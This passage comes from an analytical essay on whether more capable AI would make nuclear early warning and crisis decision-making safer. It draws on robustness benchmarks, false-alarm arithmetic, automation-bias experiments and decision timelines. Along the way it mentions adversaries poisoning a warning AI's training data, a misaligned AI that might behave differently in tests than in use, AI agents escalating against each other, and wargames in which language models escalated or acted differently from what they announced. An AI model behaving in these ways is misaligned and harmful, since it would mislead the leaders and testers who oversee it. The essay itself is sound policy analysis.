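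AGI is easier to picture, but its definitions vary. The editors of the 2025 collection did not ask contributors to use a common definition. CNAS describes AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall and colleagues define it as performing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A system could meet the looser standard years before the stricter one, and a few writers think AGI has already arrived.

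Governments would face the same problem. In 1949 British and American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. Rehman expects no comparable evidence of the first superintelligence. If a state threatened to act once its rival "reached AGI", both might be unable to tell when that had happened.

One partial solution is to ask about particular abilities instead. Pruet and colleagues, for example, ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. Researchers could study that question without agreeing on what counts as AGI, but this approach would miss any ability that nobody had thought to ask about.

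### General models already in military use

Armed forces already use general-purpose models, so drawing a sharp line between today's narrow AI and future general AI would be misleading. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Pruet and colleagues, who limited their study to general systems, describe the boundary as "increasingly blurring" because general models are taking over specialised work.

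A general model that can summarise intelligence reports, write code and draft war plans may still make serious errors in all three. The older studies' conclusions about brittleness and overtrust depend on such errors, so they can apply to a general model as well as to a launch classifier. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that AI short of superintelligence may miss things people grasp intuitively, that adversaries can manipulate it, and that leaders may rely on it too much.

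Progress may also be uneven. Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary ability in a few areas, such as hacking. A state with such a system might be able to break into its rival's networks while its analysts trusted a flawed summary of the rival's likely response.

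## Does greater capability make AI reliable enough for nuclear warning?

Of the dangers in the older studies, brittleness looks the most likely to disappear as AI improves. The argument that capability will cure it depends on five claims:

1. Warning software fails mainly because the AI is weak, and not because of its data or sensors.
2. Stronger models handle unfamiliar and manipulated inputs better.
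3. Their remaining errors would be rare enough for nuclear warning.
4. Testers could confirm this before a government relied on the system.
5. Officers would trust the system about as much as it deserved.

Stronger models tend to handle difficult inputs better, though unevenly. The bigger obstacle is that nuclear attacks are so rare. Most alarms from even a very good warning system would be false, and nobody could run enough realistic tests to be sure that a system was much better than that.

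### Four sources of error

A warning system may go wrong because it has had no real attacks to learn from, conditions are unfamiliar, an enemy is deceiving it, or a sensor is faulty. More capable AI would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

Developers have recordings of missile launches, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Recognising a single missile is therefore a fairly ordinary machine-learning problem. A large attack would be much less familiar, because it might involve hundreds of launches, jamming, and strikes on the warning satellites themselves. Developers would have to simulate such attacks, a problem Horowitz also discusses in the Texas National Security Review podcast episode *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military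 Systems* (2026).

Weather forecasting gives a rough idea of whether software can learn about extreme events from milder ones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most severe class. Models trained on strong cyclones do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with a leading physics-based forecast. The best AI model predicted storm positions better for about 90 percent of the 41 storms scored from 2025, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and its uncertainty estimates were inaccurate.

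Nuclear researchers have no attacks to withhold from a model, so they can't test it the way weather researchers can, by withholding the worst storms and then comparing the model's output with what happened. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* withheld 96 records of extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey, for such a test.

A general-purpose model might need fewer examples than a classifier. It could work out what an attack should look like from physics, military doctrine and known missile positions, much as Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles. This is an advantage over narrow machine learning, but the reasoning depends on assumptions about how the enemy would attack, and a clever enemy would try to violate them.

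Greater capability should help most in unfamiliar conditions, such as a new type of rocket or strange weather. Deception is harder to handle, because an adversary looks for whatever errors remain. Geist and Lohn report that many experts at the RAND workshops worried that an adversary could subvert "even a very capable AI" by hacking it, planting false examples in its training data or manipulating its inputs. The adversary might also have a very capable AI to help.

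Faulty sensors set a limit that no amount of reasoning can remove. AI can help to spot a fault, and Agahi suggests having it look for unusual patterns in sensor readings. But this works only if the fault leaves a trace. If a broken sensor sends exactly the readings that a real launch would produce, no analysis of those readings can separate the two. In terms of odds:

odds of attack after a signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if there is an attack ÷ chance of the signal if there is none)

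A more capable AI can extract all the information in a warning signal. But how strongly that signal indicates an attack still depends on the sensors and on how often harmless events look the same, and only information from another source can strengthen the evidence.

The same applies to bad intelligence. Agahi gives an example from the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. A strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Agahi treats the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

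### Do stronger models resist difficult inputs better?

Most of the evidence comes from tests on photographs and text, because results from real warning systems are secret. It supports the claim that greater capability improves reliability, but the effect is too weak and inconsistent to show that more capable AI would be reliable enough for nuclear warning.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models that process both images and text could tell if a given object was in a picture. Some objects were easy to recognise, while others looked unusual or had little to do with the rest of the scene. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 92 percent of the time on ordinary cases and 65 percent on the hardest ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemini on the hardest cases by about ten points but lowered GPT-4o's score,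 even on ordinary cases.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 smaller models of the same kind on pictures altered with 133 combinations of distortion and strength. Most mild distortions did little harm, but the worst distortions cut accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. The harm depended little on how bad the picture looked to a person. A slight blur, like the view through textured glass, lowered accuracy by about eight points on average, whereas severe darkening lowered it by less than two. An officer looking at a slightly blurred image would therefore have little reason to distrust the software's reading of it.

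Larger models were not reliably better. In one family, the largest model had a slightly worse maximum drop than the smallest. All of these models, and those that Lin and colleagues tested, are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what the best AI can now do. They still show that a model with a high average score can fail badly on particular inputs.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence that larger models are better at resisting deliberate manipulation. The study tested 36 image classifiers against six kinds of attack, such as geometric patterns laid over a picture. A tenfold increase in model size cut the attacks' success rate by about 13 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training data cut it by about three. The two effects are hard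 to separate because the larger models also tended to be trained on more data.

Even the best model failed on about 10 percent of the manipulated pictures. Six human volunteers labelled more than 93 percent of masked pictures correctly at every level of difficulty, though they had only ten categories to choose from. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained some models to resist the masks. The training carried over to masks with different shapes but not to masks with different colours, so an enemy who knew this could get around it by changing the colours.

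Studies conflict on whether larger language models are harder to fool. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 models and found that resistance to manipulated prompts rose with capacity, with diminishing returns in very deep models. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a model that grades text, and the middle one was generally the hardest to fool. Inserting a sentence into the text worked better as an attack on the larger models. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that larger models are not inherently more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the benefit of size as real but weak, and adds that training a model against attacks mostly protects it against the type of attack used in training.

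This may be partly because size helps more with superficial changes to a problem than with changes to its meaning. *FLUKE* (2025) altered school maths problems and gave them to three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The failure rate for spelling changes fell from 10 percent in the smallest model to 2 percent in the other two. For changes involving negation, it was 22, 17 and 18 percent, from smallest to largest.

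Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which attackers gained more than defenders from extra computing power. In the same work, larger models made better use of defensive training, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

Failure rates in these tests usually range from a few percent to more than 30 percent. The researchers deliberately chose difficult inputs, and a warning system would mostly receive easier ones. But nuclear warning needs error rates thousands or millions of times lower, and results at this level provide very little evidence about whether AI can reach them.

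### Why most alarms would be false

An illustrative example shows how low the error rate would have to be. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a warning system classifies 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests, satellite launches, large fires and sensor glitches. Suppose also that a real attack occurs on average once in 10,000 years, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm per 10,000 ambiguous events.

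Over 10,000 years the system would judge 10 million events. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, or one every ten years, and on average 0.99 true ones. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent.

Perfect detection would barely change this result, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless events. So suppose instead that better AI makes false alarms a thousand times rarer, at one per 10 million events. The system would then raise about one false alarm in 10,000 years, and the chance that an alarm is real would be

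0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1) ≈ 50 percent.

With this improvement, leaders would probably never face a false alarm, instead of facing one every decade. But if an alarm did sound, leaders deciding whether to launch would have no better than a 50% chance that it was real.

The chance of an attack also changes with events. In a tense week with 20 ambiguous events and a 1 percent chance of attack, an alarm from the original, less accurate system would be real about 83 percent of the time. If leaders had misjudged the crisis and the chance was really one in 10,000, the same alarm would be real only about 5 percent of the time. Deciding which estimate was right would take political judgement or other intelligence, not better warning software, and frightened leaders might well choose the wrong one.

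### Can anyone test such a system?

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Confirming a rate below one false alarm per 10 million events would therefore take about 30 million trials with no errors, or about 47 million with one error. At 1,000 real events a year, 30 million trials would take 30,000 years.

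Computers could run that many simulations much faster, but the simulations would not be independent tests of how the system performs in the world. If the simulator omits some effect, such as an unusual reflection or a new kind of decoy, that effect will be missing from all 30 million trials. More capable AI might build better simulators that include more of these effects, but someone would still have to check them, and there are no real attacks to check them against.

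Updates make reliability harder to establish because each new version of a model is, strictly speaking, a new system that needs new tests, and AI companies now release new versions every few months. A government could keep using one version for decades, as it does with other military equipment, but it would then give up the improvements that made AI attractive. Testers also have to assume that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a misaligned AI might not.

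Governments have long relied on reviews to find ways nuclear weapons might go off by accident or without authorization. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams warns that these reviews are based on the assumption that people can adequately test and validate a technology, which may no longer be true with AI. She wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new reviews that account for AI. Such reviews could find bad designs and missing safeguards, but they could not establish an error rate of one in 10 million.

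### Independent sensors

An easier way to make alarms trustworthy is to require two different systems to agree. Suppose each has the original rate of one false alarm per 10,000 events. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same event only once in 100 million events. The chance of detecting an attack falls from 99 to 98 percent, but an alarm from both systems is real about 91 percent of the time.

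In this example, two ordinary systems do better than one system with a thousandth of the false alarms of either. They are also easier to test, since confirming each system's error rate takes only about 30,000 trials.

This depends on the two systems' errors being independent. If the second system also raises just one in every hundred of the first system's false alarms, the chance that a joint alarm is real drops from 91 to 9 percent.

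| Warning system | False alarms in 10,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One system, one false alarm per 10,000 events | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One system, a thousand times fewer false alarms | 1 | 50% |
| Two ordinary systems, independent errors | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two ordinary systems, 1 in 100 errors shared | 10 | 9% |

Testers could hardly measure directly whether the two systems make errors independently. To show that the second system repeats fewer than one in a hundred of the first system's false alarms, they would need to see about 300 false alarms from the first with no match from the second. At one false alarm every ten years, that would take 3,000 years. Confidence that the errors are independent has to come from how the systems work, as it does with the infrared satellites and radars that the United States already compares.

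Using one AI model to interpret both satellite and radar data would introduce a common cause of error. A flaw in the model, or false examples in its training data, could make it misread both in the same way. It might also interpret a faint radar echo as a missile because it had already classified the satellite image as a launch. Either error would make the two sensors appear to confirm each other independently.

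Using a second model from another company might not help much. Lin and colleagues used two older models to pick out their hardest cases, which then proved hard for all ten models in the main test, even though those models came from several developers. The pictures may simply be hard, but a real event that was hard to interpret would cause the same problem.

This works against one of the main attractions of general AI, its ability to bring together many kinds of information. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines data from satellites, radar and other intelligence to find connections that human analysts might miss. A sensible compromise would be to keep separate software for each sensor and let a general model comment on the results. Officers would have to treat its comments as one more opinion, not as confirmation from each sensor.

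### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Even a reliable system is only useful if people trust it to the right degree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three stages that a new technology may go through:

- **Overtrust.** Early enthusiasm leads people to think that the technology works better than it does. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous for strategic stability.
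- **Undertrust.** After disappointments or accidents, people trust the technology less than they should, even though it has kept improving. Horowitz's example is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better designs that were already mature.
- **Calibration.** With knowledge and experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

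Undertrust can be deadly too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. But Horowitz also sees a use for mild undertrust in missile warning, since an officer who slightly doubts a good system is less likely to accept one of its rare errors.

He argues that faster progress might reduce accidents. If AI improves quickly, its errors become rarer and operators may gain justified confidence sooner. If it improves slowly, armed forces will probably see that it is not ready and decide not to deploy it. The risk is greatest in between, when a system is impressive enough for armed forces to deploy but still has serious faults.

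This is plausible for the task-specific tools that Horowitz has in mind, but there are two reasons to doubt it for general AI. The first is that general AI improves unevenly across tasks. Horowitz expects people to judge algorithms better as they use them more in daily life, but an officer who has seen a model write excellent code and reports every day may assume that it is just as good at recognising an attack.

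Calibration also requires feedback, and nuclear warning provides very little. In the example above, the ordinary system raises one false alarm every ten years, so about four out of five officers on a two-year posting would never see one. With the thousandfold better system, practically no officer would. Officers would have to rely on what they were told by the testers, who would have the problems already described.

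### What the experiments on automation bias found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

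In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was highest, at 25 percent, among people who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those who knew most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer is often right, so these rates measure overtrust only indirectly.

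Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials.

Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets took part three years later than the civilians and were better at the task to begin with. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for this.

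The results suggest that automation bias is not inevitable, and that undertrust deserves more attention than it usually gets. They are less informative about nuclear warning, because nobody's life was at risk and participants had no long experience of the adviser being right. The experiment also could not measure failures to notice a problem when the machine gives no alert, which in nuclear warning would mean missing an attack.

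### Do rarer errors make people worse at catching them?

More reliable AI would probably increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate machine is not necessarily more dangerous overall, even if officers catch fewer of its false alarms. Suppose officers catch half of the false alarms from an ordinary system, and none from a system that raises them a thousand times less often. The number that get past them still falls by a factor of 500. But worse checking can outweigh a small gain in accuracy. If the machine raised a third fewer false alarms and officers went from catching half of them to catching none, more would get through than before.

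A low average error rate offers less protection against deliberate deception, because an attacker who found an input that fooled the system could use it at the worst possible moment. By then, the system's good record would have led officers to trust its output. The case for keeping people alert is therefore strongest where an intelligent opponent may try to fool the system.

One remedy is to plant occasional errors for officers to find. This might work in training, but in a live warning system someone could mistake a planted error for an attack.

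### How capable AI could reduce false alarms

The fair comparison is with today's officers and warning systems, which nobody has tested on 30 million events either. Agahi notes that technical failures have already caused several nuclear false alarms, and Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes too. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out an argument that better analysis could also mean fewer missed attacks.

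In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile.

A general model could do much more, such as checking within seconds whether a suspected launch matched an announced satellite launch, whether engineers had just replaced a part in the sensor, and whether the other country's forces were behaving as they would before an attack. Agahi doubts that AI understands political and military context well enough to judge whether a launch is a real threat. That objection weakens as models improve, and a model can notice a fact that a hurried officer has missed without understanding the context perfectly.

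The safest way to use such a model would be to let it dismiss alarms but not raise them. Suppose it correctly dismisses 90 percent of the ordinary system's false alarms and wrongly dismisses 1 percent of real ones. Leaders would face a false alarm about once a century instead of once a decade. People could partly test both figures. Testing the model on a few hundred past events would show whether it dismisses most harmless ones, and about 300 recorded missile launches without an error would support the 1 percent figure, at least for launches like those recorded.

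Nearly all the remaining alarms would still be false, so leaders would need other evidence before acting. But with fewer alarms, they would have fewer chances to make a terrible mistake.

Using a model to screen out false warnings also creates a new way to miss an attack, since an enemy would try to make the model dismiss a real one. A state that is confident it could still retaliate can accept that risk, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal has more reason to want every possible warning, even if some are false.

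## Would more capable AI give leaders more time or less?

A more accurate warning system would force leaders into fewer rushed decisions, but it would not give them more time for those that remained. One concern in the older studies was that AI would leave them even less. Whether it does depends on what sets the deadline. A missile's flight time doesn't depend on the defender's software, so faster analysis leaves leaders more of that time to think. In a conventional war, the deadline depends largely on how fast the enemy acts, and the enemy can use AI to act faster.

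### The thirty-minute timeline

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack if the president wanted to launch its silo-based missiles before Russian warheads reached them.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust | Physics |
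| 1–4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that this is an attack | Mostly analysis, which AI could speed up |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers | Mostly people |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | People, though AI could make the briefing clearer |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | Physics |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | People |
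| 17–20 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | People and communications |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and prepare the missiles | People, as a safeguard |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos | Machinery |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | Physics |

On this account the president has about seven minutes to deliberate, which fits the Congressional Research Service's figure of less than ten. Lewis allows two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*. Estimates of the time needed after the decision also vary. Blair allows ten minutes until the last missile has left its silo. In a 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019), missiles are at high altitude about seven minutes after a decision. Andrew Brown of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives two minutes for the launch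 process.

If AI cut the first assessment from three minutes to one, and better software halved the time needed to reach the president and advisers, the briefing would end five and a half minutes after launch instead of ten. The president would then have eleven and a half minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

But the radars would still not detect the missiles until minute 10 at the earliest, so all the extra time would come while only satellites had reported an attack. To give the president more time after the radars confirmed the attack, the government would have to shorten the steps that follow the decision, and some of those steps verify that the order is genuine.

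Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress. They wrote that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes in a large attack, and suggested that the United States could prioritize reducing false alarms instead.

They also stressed that a president can always choose to wait. The submarines at sea would survive an attack, so confidence in them gives a president much more time than faster software could.

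### A ten-minute attack

A submarine close to the coast could fire its missiles on a depressed trajectory, a lower, flatter path than usual. Pimpale (2026) estimates in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that such a missile could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. On Blair's timeline, it would land just as the president's briefing ended.

AI could not make launch on warning work against such an attack. Even if missiles needed only seven minutes to get clear after a decision, the president would have to decide by minute 3, before the warning teams had made their first report.

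This threat may be more limited than it sounds. Gronlund and Wright calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (1992) that missiles of the time could attack bomber bases in this way but would need manoeuvring warheads to hit hardened targets. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to use the technique. Both assessments are old, however, and Chambers and colleagues report that potential adversaries are developing fast manoeuvring weapons.

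Among threats to decision time, Chambers and colleagues worry most about an attack on national leaders by cruise missiles or hypersonic gliders, which current warning systems are poorly suited to detecting. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection until they hit. AI might help a good deal if it could find faint traces of such missiles in existing sensor data. A few minutes' warning could be enough to get the president to safety, and a president who expected to survive would feel less pressure to launch immediately.

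### How AI could give time back

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz makes the optimistic case that software could give leaders more time to reason by recognising a launch sooner. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement, which people tend to fall back on under time pressure, and slower, deliberate reasoning.

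AI could also help leaders make better use of the time they have. Chambers and colleagues found that in the most urgent cases a president would probably get information by voice or video call, without visual aids like those presidents have for hurricanes. The US military was developing a better display in 2019. A general-purpose model could also answer the president's questions during the call, such as how many people each option would probably kill. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", as Shanahan reports.

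AI would probably give leaders the most extra time by detecting unusual activity before any launch. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice departures from it. Chambers and colleagues write that this capability has since withered. AI could watch for such departures continuously, which might give a government hours or days to prepare.

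Analysts might read too much into what they saw. Chambers and colleagues consider this risk manageable because an early warning would lead to planning, not directly to a launch. They may be underestimating it, because if the planning included sending more submarines to sea, the other side's AI might report this as a sign of attack.

The thirty-minute attack is also the least likely situation Chambers and colleagues consider. They think an American president is more likely to face a nuclear decision after an adversary has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, with hours or days to respond. Staff would then have to work out what the adversary intended and adapt existing war plans. AI could save much more time on this work than on detecting missiles.

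### Why rivals may take it away

An enemy's AI can also take away more time than a government's own AI saves. Suppose a government needs six hours to understand an enemy's move and prepare a response, and the enemy's next move comes after twelve. Its leaders have six hours to think. If AI cuts the preparation to one hour, they have eleven. But if the enemy's AI lets it make its next move after three hours, they have only two, a third of what they had before either side used AI.

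In this example, leaders gain time only if AI saves their side more hours than it saves the enemy. Both sides could lose time this way, even with excellent AI.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use advanced AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks" (Breaking Defense, *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says*, 2026). So STRATCOM expects AI to speed up its own decisions and fears that it could speed up its adversaries' decisions too.

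Armed forces may even want to leave an enemy too little time to respond. An article from the National Defense University describes how AI for military decisions could limit an adversary's possible responses and "compress opportunities for political intervention". More capable AI would presumably do this more effectively.

Ships still have to sail and crews still have to reload, which limits how fast a war can go. AI would therefore speed up planning, hacking and jamming more than the movement of forces. But a government might fear a sudden defeat long before it was close to one.

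Such a government might adopt launch on warning or, as the older studies warned, delegate authority to launch. Delegating avoids a rushed decision during a crisis, but the government must then decide beforehand, without knowing the circumstances.

Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that many states would go this far. Their nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, and leaders generally want to keep control of escalation. As in his 2019 study, he expects automation to tempt mainly states that doubt they could retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

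He also sees a complication when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because conventional attacks could put nuclear forces at risk. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to help commanders decide faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the strategy's plan to integrate nuclear command. Integration could give leaders more complete information, but an enemy trying to slow conventional operations might also damage nuclear communications. The president might then have to decide with less information and less time.

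Pimpale expects some of these effects before AI produces any new weapon. States that believed AI research would weaken their deterrents would have reason to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. If so, rapid progress in AI could increase the pressure to decide quickly even while the military balance stayed the same.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand a nuclear decision to a machine. This objection is plausible for the launch decision, but less reassuring about the many smaller military decisions that determine how much time a leader has. Armed forces may well give some of those to AI agents.

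### When automated systems react to each other

Older automated weapons usually did one job, such as shooting down incoming missiles. An AI agent could read intelligence, send out drones, jam a radar and change its plan as the enemy responded. A misunderstanding in one part of a conflict could therefore spread quickly to other parts.

In a crisis between two navies that use AI agents to protect their ships, one side's agent might lose contact with a drone and send several more to look for it. The other side's agent might interpret this as preparation for an attack and jam the drones' signals. The first agent might then treat the jamming as hostile and move missile launchers into position. Each step may be reasonable given the information the agent has. If each reaction takes thirty seconds, the agents could react twenty times in the ten minutes it takes to get a defence minister on the phone.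 Each side's leaders would then receive an accurate report that the other side had escalated.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) refers to this kind of process when it argues that escalation need not start with an AI deciding to begin a war. Shanahan similarly warns that small errors could spread between connected AI systems and reinforce one another. He expects enforcing limits on what agents may do to be much harder than directing them towards a task.

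A more capable agent might wait because it realised that the drones were part of a search. But its commanders might not allow this if they thought the enemy would take advantage of the delay.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that shorter decision times would also weaken hotlines between governments. A call can clear up a misunderstanding only if leaders make it before their forces have acted. Rendall and colleagues add that the superpowers took decades to develop ways to manage nuclear crises, and that none exist for crises involving AI more advanced than people.

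The 2010 flash crash in the American stock market is a well-documented case of automated systems affecting one another. On 6 May, a program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. High-frequency trading programs bought some of them and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one fourteen-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Share prices plunged, then largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation.

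The futures exchange automatically stopped trading for everyone for five seconds, which helped prices steady soon afterwards. Many firms had also stopped their own programs, but this made matters worse because it left fewer buyers, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. A state that stopped its AI agents during a crisis might likewise feel exposed unless its rival did the same, and no authority like the exchange could stop both.

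Comparing military escalation to the crash exaggerates how easily a conflict could escalate in some ways. Trading programs can complete thousands of deals without anyone's approval, while armies move slowly and a nuclear launch normally needs a human order. But the comparison also understates the danger, because the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Military agents at war would also face opponents trying to deceive them. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can together produce an outcome none of their owners wanted, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen between armed forces or how far it would go.

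### Would the pressure remain if AI were excellent?

Even if both sides had AI that analysed every situation as well as the evidence allowed, speed would remain a problem, though a smaller one. Quick decisions would contain fewer mistakes, and Rendall and colleagues accept that giving decisions to AI could make them more rational.

Each side would still gain by acting before the other, however, so the reason to hurry would remain and might even grow. While an officer's judgement is better than the AI's, a commander who waits for the officer gets a better decision. Once the AI's judgement is better, waiting may bring no military benefit. Strong AI would therefore weaken one of the main practical reasons for keeping people involved in fast-moving operations.

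Shanahan judges that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Two armed forces with advanced AI have not yet faced each other in a nuclear crisis, so this judgment rests on reasoning more than evidence. The reasoning is stronger for conventional war, where rivals can keep shortening each other's deadlines, than for missile warning, where the flight time limits what either side can do. A state with secure submarines could also let its rival move faster without rushing its own nuclear decision.

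## What happens when general AI models advise leaders in a nuclear crisis?

AI can affect what leaders believe as well as how long they have to decide. General-purpose models already do some of the work that informs those beliefs. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to other concerns at the Pentagon. It is mostly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI to support analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

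### How advice shapes a decision

Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan, and a Chinese missile brigade drives some of its mobile missiles out of their bases. A model that summarizes the night's intelligence might put this on the first page and leave out a report that the brigade disperses its missiles every autumn. It might also describe the move as preparation for an attack, when the brigade was trying to protect the missiles from one. A second model might then draft the possible responses: raise the alert level, bomb the launchers with conventional weapons, or threaten a nuclear strike. Humans would still make every decision, and the president could reject all three options, but with little time might not think of another, such as a private message to Beijing.

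Herbert Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes planning and monitoring events from deciding to use nuclear weapons and giving the orders to carry out that decision. Planning and monitoring go on all the time, so AI has far more chances to influence them. Lin also questions what having a human "in the loop" means, since that depends partly on who or what informs the president.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had used AI to prepare. The report, which circulated across the US military, said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a CNN story that relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits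 Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

*CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, adds that armed troops were ready to board when officers rechecked the intelligence and found that the claim came from a chatbot. People familiar with such systems told CNN that the model was probably a repackaged commercial one, which had mixed public information with internal reports.

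It is unclear how much of the mistake was the chatbot's and how much was the analyst's. Intelligence agencies also made serious errors before they had AI, including about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, takes the incident as evidence of the limits of keeping a human in the loop, but the evidence is mixed. Several people passed the report on before a human check stopped the operation.

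### Simulated nuclear crises

Outsiders can't watch armed forces use AI in a real crisis, so researchers have tested commercial models in simulated ones. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the study as finding that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. In rare cases, the models used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

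The most detailed simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

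On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast each other's next move, announced what they would do, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and the rest ranged from keeping the peace through conventional war and nuclear threats to destroying the enemy's cities.

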